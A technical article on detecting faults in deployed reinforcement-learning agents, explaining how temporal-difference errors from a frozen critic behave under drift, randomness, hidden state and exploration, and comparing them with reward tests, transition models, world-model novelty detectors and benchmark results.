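The monitor can miss a slow decline in reward if the critic keeps learning. If the critic's learning rate is 0.01 and the reward falls by 0.001 per step, the TD error settles at −0.1. It is still −0.1 after 10,000 steps, when the reward has fallen by 10. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the magnitude of their average is well below the threshold of 0.2 that White used for a learning critic. With a frozen critic, the error would be −10.

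Freezing the critic solves the problem of gradual drift only if the critic stays frozen. A team that retrains and recalibrates every month can absorb the same drift in monthly steps, each too small to raise an alarm. Keeping the original critic and running it occasionally on new data takes little computing time. Its errors will also reflect all the team's deliberate changes, so somebody has to record those changes and allow for them.

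Continued learning can even make a useless prediction look accurate. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (*Adaptive Behavior*, 2023) illustrate this with a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One estimator always repeats the last value it received, so it rises after the signal does. Another makes an imperfect forecast that rises beforehand. The first has the lower total error in their example, although only the second could warn of a collision before it happened.

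The same problem appeared in a simulated room in Minecraft, where an agent learned to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One version used 100 randomly chosen pixels from the agent's view. The other had a single constant input, so it could only keep adjusting one number towards what the agent had just felt. Over 250,000 steps, the constant-input version accumulated less error than the pixel version on RUPEE, White's measure for judging predictions. But when the agent used the constant-input prediction to learn whether there was a wall to its left or right, the results were badly wrong. For example, the agent predicted a wall on its left while turning away from it.

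Kearney and colleagues could tell the versions apart by dividing the size of each learned weight by its step size. If an input has a large weight and a small step size, the prediction relies on that input and has finished learning about it. This check needs a learning method that adjusts the step sizes, and they tested it only in this simple room. Freezing the predictions is a simpler test for a monitor, because a frozen version with a constant input outputs the same number even when the signal changes.

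### False alarms from random rewards and rare events

Even a perfect critic's errors are zero only on average. If a state gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and the episode then ends, the state's correct value is 5 and every error there is +5 or −5.

The average squared TD error includes both randomness in the environment and the critic's mistakes, which explains some of Zitovsky and colleagues' results. Raw squared errors worked well for choosing policies in a bicycle task with little randomness, but much worse in a noisy health-care simulation.

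Calibration on nominal data allows for this randomness, but only while the agent visits each state about as often as it did in that data. The robot in the earlier example spends half its time on carpet, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and half on ice, where the standard deviation is 5. Its average squared error is 12.5. If new orders keep it on the ice, the average doubles to 25, although both surfaces are unchanged and the critic is as good as before. Estimating a separate spread for each state, as described earlier, prevents this false alarm.

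Rare events cause false alarms when the calibration data don't include them. Suppose a robot finds the lift out of service on one run in 200, which its operators consider normal. There is a 61% chance that 99 calibration runs contain no such event (0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.61). A fleet of 50 robots making 20 runs each per day will have about five of these events a day, and each may raise an alarm if the calibration runs contained none. The operators would need 598 calibration runs for a 95% chance of recording at least one.

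It is usually less work to start with fewer runs and add false alarms to the nominal data after someone has reviewed them. However, adding them makes the monitor less sensitive to real faults that look the same. Once ten-minute waits at the lift are in the nominal data, the monitor may also miss a ten-minute wait caused by a broken wheel.

### Exploratory actions

Some agents keep taking random actions after deployment, either to go on learning or because their policy chooses between actions by chance. In the corridor, suppose the robot turns back at B on one visit in 20 and otherwise walks forward. The correct values for this policy are about 8.02 at A, 8.91 at B and 10 at C. The errors at B are:

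- Walking forward: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 8.91 = +0.09
- Turning back: 0 + 0.9 × 8.02 − 8.91 = −1.69

The temporal-difference errors at this position average zero, as they should, and their standard deviation is 0.39. The error from turning back is more than four standard deviations below average, so an alarm set at four standard deviations for this position would fire on one visit in 20.

Switching off the random actions removes these alarms, but the critic then gives a steady error of +0.09 at B, so the team has to recalibrate. If the agent needs the random actions, the software can mark them and score those steps with a Q critic, provided its values for such rare actions are accurate. Ignoring the marked steps would be simpler, but it would hide any accident that a random action caused.

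### Hidden state

A critic with no input for rain can produce runs of errors that set off a CUSUM alarm. Suppose a drive takes 30 minutes on dry days and 40 on wet days, and one day in five is wet. The critic predicts the average, 32 minutes. With each minute counted as a reward of −1 and γ = 1, the errors over a drive add up to +2 on a dry day and −8 on a wet day. These totals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4.

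On a wet day, the TD error deviates from its mean by two standard deviations. A CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 adds 1.5 to its sum each wet day and passes a threshold of 5 on the fourth wet day in a row. If one day in five is wet and wet days are independent, the probability that any given four days are all wet is 1 in 625. Wet days tend to cluster, so such runs are more common than that. The alarm correctly detects that the drives are slower than average, but nothing about the road or the car has changed.

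Adding a rain sensor to the critic's inputs fixes this without changing the policy. The critic then predicts 40 minutes as soon as the sensor detects rain, so a wet drive produces an error at the start and none afterwards. If no sensor is available, a critic with a memory of recent steps may infer rain from slow traffic. Both options require retraining the critic on enough wet and dry days. Calibrating on a whole year of data instead is simpler, but it raises the threshold, so the monitor detects real faults later.

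### An undertrained critic

Temporal-difference learning often spreads information backwards from a reward one step at a time. If training in the corridor stops too early, the critic may have learned that C is worth 10 but still give A and B a value of 0. A normal run then produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9 at B.

If the robot visits B more often than it did during calibration, the average error rises although nothing is wrong. With the same critic, the error when the robot turns back at B is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, whereas a correct critic gives −1.71. A monitor without a separate baseline for each position would therefore miss this event.

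More training on the fixed policy is the obvious remedy, but it requires more data and can lead to overfitting. A team should therefore compare predicted values with actual returns on held-out runs, and check the TD errors. The more accurate of the two humanoid critics in the table above had a typical TD error of about 22 (the square root of 484) in a simulation with no randomness, which would make small faults hard to detect.

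## How the signal compares with other ways of monitoring an agent

A TD monitor needs a critic for the running policy and a reward for every step it scores. Other detectors need only one of these or neither, so they detect different problems. In the corridor example, a test on the rewards alone detects a halved reward at the door. But if the robot slips from C back to A, the reward on that step is 0 as usual, so the test can't detect the problem until the reward at the door is late. A model that predicts the robot's next position detects the slip immediately but can't detect the halved reward. The TD error responds to both, provided the critic is accurate.

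### Testing the rewards alone

Rewards within an episode are often correlated, and some steps are much noisier than others. Standard tests for a falling average don't account for either, so they can leave much of the evidence unused. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test that accounts for both. It works for a trained agent with a fixed policy and needs only the rewards from a set of normal episodes.

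The main example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah that has to run as fast as possible. In 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, rewards hundreds of steps apart were correlated. The correlation between two rewards depended on how far apart they were and where they fell in the episode. The variance of the rewards also kept changing until the end of the episode.

The test adds up the rewards with weights

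W = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances between the steps, and 1 is a column of ones. It raises an alarm when the weighted sum is too low. If the rewards are independent, each weight is simply one divided by that step's variance.

Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each reward by 1. The table compares three ways of adding up the rewards.

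| Method | Weights | Fall in the sum | Standard deviation of the sum | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 and 1 | 2 | 10.05 | 0.20 |
| Divide by standard deviation | 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| Divide by variance | 1 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.00 |

The plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes as the variance-weighted sum to give equally strong evidence. Greenberg and Mannor prove that, if the rewards are jointly normal and the fault lowers them all equally, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fault more often than theirs. The table is also relevant to TD monitors with a separate spread for each state, where dividing each error by its standard deviation shows how unusual that error is, but dividing by the variance is better for finding a uniform fall.

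Some faults lower the rewards in only part of an episode. To detect these, a second version of the test applies the same transformation but adds up only the steps that look worst afterward. In the experiments, it included the worst 90% of the steps.

Greenberg and Mannor control false alarms with a bootstrap, which resamples recorded data to estimate how a statistic varies. They draw whole normal episodes at random and join them into a long artificial record. They run every test along that record and keep the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme in normal operation). After many repetitions, they choose the threshold that would raise an alarm in only 5% of the records. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them.

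For HalfCheetah, each record covered 50 episodes, so a 5% false-alarm rate means roughly one false alarm per 1,000 episodes. In fresh normal runs, the false-alarm rates were close to the target. A team could use the same procedure for TD errors. The procedure assumes that episodes are independent, so a week of rain could still cause more false alarms than expected.

Greenberg and Mannor compared their tests with the average reward, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, a standard test for changes in several correlated measurements. When they increased the penalty for the agent's movements, their tests detected the change in every case, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests did very poorly. In Pendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the average-reward test missed the change even when the penalty tripled. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first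 100 steps of an episode than with ten complete episodes, because the later steps added so much noise.

The weighting can also hide a fault. Lengthening the pendulum's pole lowered some rewards but slightly raised those with the largest weights, so the test for a uniform fall missed the fault. Running several tests together gave reasonable results in every scenario. The method also needs plenty of data to estimate Σ. In HalfCheetah, 300 normal episodes were enough to set the false-alarm rate reliably once the rewards were averaged in blocks of 25 steps.

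### When a critic makes the covariance unnecessary

If the critic is correct and the state is Markov, successive TD errors are uncorrelated, so the monitor doesn't need the covariances between steps. A critic can also remove noise that no weighting of the rewards could remove.

Suppose a delivery takes ten steps. The weather raises or lowers all ten rewards by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 2, and each reward also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fault then lowers every reward by 1. The total falls by 10, but its standard deviation is √(10² × 2² + 10) = 20.2, so the fall is only 0.5 standard deviations and is hard to tell from bad weather using the rewards alone. Greenberg and Mannor's weights don't help, because the ten steps are alike and so get the same weight.

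How much a critic helps depends on its inputs. With γ = 1:

- If the inputs show the weather from the start, each error contains only the independent noise. The sum of the errors has a standard deviation of 3.2, so the fall of 10 is 3.2 standard deviations.
- If the inputs show the weather only after the first step, the first error contains the weather's effect on the whole delivery and has a standard deviation of 20. A plain sum of the errors is then no better than the total reward. Dividing each error by its variance makes the first one almost irrelevant, and the fall is 3.0 standard deviations.
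- If the inputs never show the weather, each error is just the reward minus its average, and the critic gives no advantage.

With a good critic, the monitor therefore needs variances but not covariances. If the critic lacks important inputs, the team can account for any remaining correlations by applying Greenberg and Mannor's test to the TD errors.

### Predicting the next state

A *transition model* predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the monitor measures how far the actual next state is from the prediction. On the slow bridge, the actual clock reading at the far end would be ten minutes later than the model predicted.

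The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses several neural networks that each predict a range of possible next states. It draws samples from every network and scores the step by the squared distance from the actual state to the nearest sample. Using the nearest sample helps when an action has several normal results. If a robot on ice slides left half the time and right half the time, a single average prediction would be straight ahead, which is wrong on every step. With samples on both sides, one is usually close to where the robot actually went, so the step gets a low score.

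A transition error includes every variable in the state, whether or not it affects the reward. It can therefore reveal a danger that the reward leaves out, such as children on the pavement, but it can also cause a false alarm when a street lamp flickers. The TD error filters out such changes if the critic has learned that they don't matter.

### Detecting novelty with a world model

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model called DreamerV2 to detect lasting changes in how the environment looks or behaves. The model computes a probability distribution over internal states from the history of the episode and the current camera image. The detector also computes this distribution from the history alone, the image alone, and neither.

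It compares the distributions using the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero if they are identical. In normal operation, the detector expects

KL(both, history) ≤ KL(both, neither) − KL(both, image)

where "both" means the distribution based on the history and the image together. If the inequality fails, the detector raises an alarm.

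For example, suppose the divergence from "both" is normally 1 for the history alone, 3 for the image alone and 10 for neither. The inequality holds because 1 is less than 10 − 3 = 7. If the environment changes and the history no longer predicts what the camera shows, the divergence for the history alone might rise to 9. The inequality then fails because 9 is greater than 7.

This bound has no threshold to tune, but it also doesn't let the operator choose the false-alarm rate. Zollicoffer and colleagues value the lack of a threshold because, they argue, tuning one requires some idea of the changes to come, though nominal data alone are enough to set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. They report false-positive rates of at most 0.01. If that rate is per step, it allows up to 8,640 false alarms a day at ten steps a second.

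The tests covered grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. The method detected invisible cars in the game Freeway almost immediately, but took an average of 53 steps to detect a change called OneArm in the game Boxing. It took 113 steps to detect increased damping in a four-legged robot, and its scores there separated normal from changed conditions barely better than chance. An older detector, RIQN, was often faster on the simulated robots, but its false-positive rate averaged 28% on them and reached 68% in one task.

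Unfamiliar but normal situations can also trigger the alarm. In one grid world, the agent had learned to go through a door from left to right, so the world model had rarely processed images of the door from the other side. The researchers disabled the goal to test whether the detector would flag the change, but it often flagged the view back through the open door instead. Its accuracy was 49%, and rose to 91% after training from both sides of the door.

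Zollicoffer and colleagues reject falling rewards as a warning sign because rewards may be rare and an alarm may come too late to prevent harm. This objection is strong against tests that use only rewards but weaker against TD errors, because a critic can lower its forecast before the reward falls, as in the example of the drive home when it starts to rain. If the problem doesn't show up in the critic's inputs, the objection applies fully to TD errors too.

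### Eight detectors on a moon lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, the July 2026 benchmark, shows how much the best detector depends on the type of fault. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights of a simulated moon lander, then tested them on nine types of fault, with 20 flights per type. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166.

The study's main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The study compares each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free twin flight, because many detectors' scores drift during normal flights. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 when faulty steps were compared with earlier steps of the same flight, but only 0.54 when they were compared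 with the twin flights.

The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-positive rate is the share of normal steps above the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured with a separate threshold set on normal flights, and a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Average delay (steps) |
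|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
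| Larger movements on every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Larger movements after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Movements that gradually grow larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

The time-series detector compares recent averages, variances and similar statistics with normal ones. The density detector measures how common a state was in normal flights. Both work well when a fault makes the readings look strange. A delayed reading looks normal by itself, so a delay is much harder to detect.

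An operator could not expect results as good as those in the table, because nobody knows in advance which fault will occur. Averaged over all nine faults, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.874 and the time-series detector 0.839. PEDM is also the detector mentioned earlier that took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 49 for the time-series detector.

None of the eight detectors uses the TD error, but the formula gives a prediction for delayed observations. The benchmark adds this fault to the recording after a normal flight, so the rewards stay correct while the states are k steps old. For a V critic, the error at step t becomes

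δ(t − k) + r(t) − r(t − k)

where r(t) is the reward on step t. The two rewards often have similar averages, so the mean error may hardly change. But if rewards vary from step to step, the spread of the errors grows. A TD monitor that also tracks spread might therefore detect this fault, on which the best of the eight detectors did poorly.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) later extended the benchmark to walking robots and a simple video game. They compared 15 detectors, using ten separately trained policies in each environment. The main results cover the four faults that they could vary reliably in every environment: sensor noise, missing readings, a shift in all readings and stuck actuators. They chose the severity levels before running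 any detector, so these couldn't favour a particular method.

The ACTI detector uses two models, one trained to predict the next state and the other to infer the previous state. It takes the difference between their log-likelihoods, compares it with the normal difference at that point in the episode, and averages the result over 20 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) | Computing time per step (microseconds) |
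|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 13 | 222 |
| DEXTER (hundreds of time-series features) | 0.905 | 46 | 18,439 |
| Simple time-series features | 0.898 | 39 | 14 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 53 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM on the state | 0.740 | 183 | 2.6 |

Removing the backward model and keeping only the forward model left AUROC about the same and raised alarms two steps sooner, so the study recommends the simpler version. Averaging over 20 steps improved AUROC by 0.04 but delayed alarms by four steps. Calibrating separately for each point in the episode raised alarms 16 steps sooner. Averaging and separate calibration would both be easy to add to a TD monitor.

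The short delays come with many false alarms. Most detectors used a threshold that about 5% of normal steps exceed. At ten steps a second, that is about 43,000 steps a day, though many would belong to the same alarm. The delays would be longer with a threshold that allowed only one false alarm a day, and the study doesn't report them.

In a check especially relevant to TD errors, Mittag and colleagues changed the rewards but not the states or actions. The scores of the 15 detectors stayed the same, because none of them uses rewards. A CUSUM that did use rewards had an AUROC of 0.51 for the mildest change and 0.96 for the most severe. A team that relies on a transition model therefore needs a second monitor for the reward, but the check doesn't show whether that monitor needs a critic.

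### Two features instead of 794

Simple detectors can do as well as complicated ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two features for each sensor. The average of the last ten readings reveals a lasting shift, and the similarity between the latest reading and the nine before it reveals a change in the short-term pattern. An isolation forest then turns these features into an anomaly score based on how easily random splits separate a point from the others.

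For noise added to the observations in a pole-balancing task, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.81 to 0.93 for DEXTER, which computes 794 features per sensor, and 0.51 to 0.62 for PEDM. Training took about two seconds for DEEDEE, four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

According to the paper's text, DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests of observation noise, but in its table PEDM is ahead in one, at 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM was also much better at detecting severe changes to the actions of a simulated reaching arm. When noise disturbed the actions, for example, its AUROC was 0.99 and DEEDEE's was 0.65. This fits the moon-lander results, where simple statistics worked best for detecting strange readings and transition models worked best for detecting most changes in how the lander moved. Since DEEDEE takes so little compute, a new TD monitor should at least be compared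 with it.

### Change points in a world that drifts

Change-point detection estimates when a process switched from one set of rules to another. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies it to an agent that learns a separate policy for each set of conditions. The method uses the general form of CUSUM described earlier, adding up log probability ratios from learned models of the next state and the reward. Unlike the transition detectors above, it can respond to a change that affects only the reward.

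If the probabilities before and after the change are both known, a threshold of |log α| keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α per step. The worst-case average delay is approximately |log α| divided by the KL divergence between the new and old conditions. For one false alarm a day at ten steps a second, the threshold is log(864,000) = 13.7. A shift of one standard deviation in a normally distributed signal has a KL divergence of 0.5, so the delay is about 27 steps, close to the 24 calculated earlier for CUSUM on TD errors. In practice, the method has to learn its models from data, which makes the guarantee less certain.

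Conditions may also drift smoothly, leaving no clear change point to find. Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, ran the method of Alegre and colleagues on a smoothly varying signal. With a slightly more sensitive setting, it detected 34 change points, none of which marked a sensible boundary. This is a single example, but the difficulty applies to any smooth drift.

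Hamadanian and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two conditions and checking whether it exceeds a limit. A TD monitor with a frozen critic does something similar when it compares current errors with a fixed set of nominal errors. This comparison is valid even if the change was gradual. The nominal data must still cover ordinary variation, such as seasonal changes, or the monitor will raise false alarms.

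### Monitoring robots without a reward

Robots that learn by imitation often have no reward to monitor. An *action consistency* monitor instead compares the policy's successive plans. Suppose a robot plans its next 16 movements, carries out eight and then makes a new plan. The two plans overlap for eight movements, and the monitor measures how much they differ there. A large difference can mean that the policy is switching between ways of doing the task. A robot can make consistent plans while carrying an empty gripper to the bin, so this monitor would miss that mistake.

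*Progress prediction* estimates how much of the task is complete and raises an alarm when progress stalls or reverses. As with the predicted probability of success, each change in the estimate is a TD error if γ is 1 and no reward comes before the end. A normal step gives a small positive error, so the monitor must compare δ with its normal level rather than zero. The method depends on an accurate progress estimate, which many of the robot value models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 couldn't provide reliably.

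Episode length can make any of these monitors look better than it is. Episodes often end early when the robot succeeds and continue until the time limit when it fails. Suppose successful episodes last 200 steps, failed ones last 1,000, and a useless detector gives every step a random score. If researchers compare the highest score in each episode, a failed episode will score higher than a successful one with probability 1,000/1,200, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold that 0.1% of steps exceed, the detector flags 63% of failures and 18% of successes.

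A fair evaluation compares runs over the same number of steps, so the comparison should stop when a successful run ends. Researchers can test the evaluation with a detector that assigns random scores. If its AUROC is well above 0.5, the evaluation is giving longer runs higher scores because of their length.

### Choosing and combining detectors

The table summarises what each type of monitor needs after deployment and what it can miss.

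| Monitor | Needs | Best suited to | Can miss | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | States, rewards and a frozen critic | Changes in reward or expected reward | Changes that leave expected reward the same | Immediate if the critic's inputs show the problem, otherwise when rewards change |
| Weighted reward test | Rewards from repeated episodes | Lasting falls in reward | Harm that the reward leaves out | Within an episode or after many |
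| Transition model | States, actions and a learned model | Changed movement or faulty actuators | Faulty rewards | Immediate for large errors, slower for small ones |
| World-model bound | Images, actions and a world model | New objects or rules | Faulty rewards and subtle physical changes | Immediate to more than 100 steps |
| State density or time-series features | States | Strange or noisy readings | Familiar states with new consequences | Often within a few steps |
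| Action consistency | The policy's successive plans | Indecision | Confident mistakes | Each time the robot makes a new plan |
| Progress prediction | Observations and a progress model | Stalled tasks | Failures that look like progress | Usually several steps |

If the agent has a measurable reward and a usable critic, the best pair is probably a TD monitor and a transition model. The transition model can detect changes that don't affect the expected reward, and the TD monitor can detect faults in the reward itself. If there is no critic but rewards arrive on most steps, Greenberg and Mannor's test can replace the TD monitor. If rewards are rare or unavailable, a transition model is a better starting point, with DEEDEE as an alternative that needs less compute.

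Either monitor should be able to raise an alarm on its own. Requiring both to trigger would reduce false alarms but hide the faults that only one can detect. To keep the total at one false alarm a day, the team can allow each monitor one every two days. The bootstrap described above can set a joint threshold more efficiently, because it counts simultaneous alarms as one.

### A fair test for the TD error

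The benchmark results do not show whether a TD monitor would detect faults sooner than the alternatives. Researchers could find out by extending *OOD-RL-Bench* to compare TD errors from V and Q critics with Greenberg and Mannor's reward test, a transition model, DEEDEE, and separate prediction errors for the reward and the next state, like those in the March 2026 study by Domberg and Schildbach.

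The comparison should use the same alarm rule for every signal, such as CUSUM with a separate baseline for each phase of the task, because a good rule could make a poor signal look better. White's Unexpected Demon Error and DeepADMR can then be tested as complete monitors with their own rules. The critic and the transition model should have networks of similar size and learn from the same amount of data.

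The test should introduce faults during live runs. Five of the benchmark's nine faults alter only the recording, so the policy never reacts to them and the rewards stay normal. That puts a TD monitor at a disadvantage, because a real sensor fault can lead to bad actions and lower rewards. The test also needs faults that the benchmark lacks, such as halved, drifting or missing rewards. It should also include harmless changes, such as new scenery, to measure how often each monitor raises an alarm when the agent is still performing its task.

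Before running any detector, researchers should set each fault's severity by how much it reduces the true reward. They should train at least ten policies per environment and treat each policy as one observation, since flights by the same policy tend to behave alike. With the highest-score threshold described earlier, a false-alarm rate of 1% per run requires 99 calibration runs, far more than the benchmark's 30.

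A comparison of monitors should mainly report detection delay, along with the reward lost before the alarm, with every monitor set to the same measured false-alarm rate. It should count runs without an alarm separately, because averaging them in at the maximum delay makes a monitor that often raises no alarm look like one that raises it late.

The most informative comparison is between the TD error and the separate prediction errors of a reward model and a transition model. The critic adds something if it warns earlier of a falling reward, or if it ignores harmless changes that trigger alarms from the transition model. If the separate errors do as well in both respects, a team could use the two models without the critic, which would also make the cause of an alarm easier to find.
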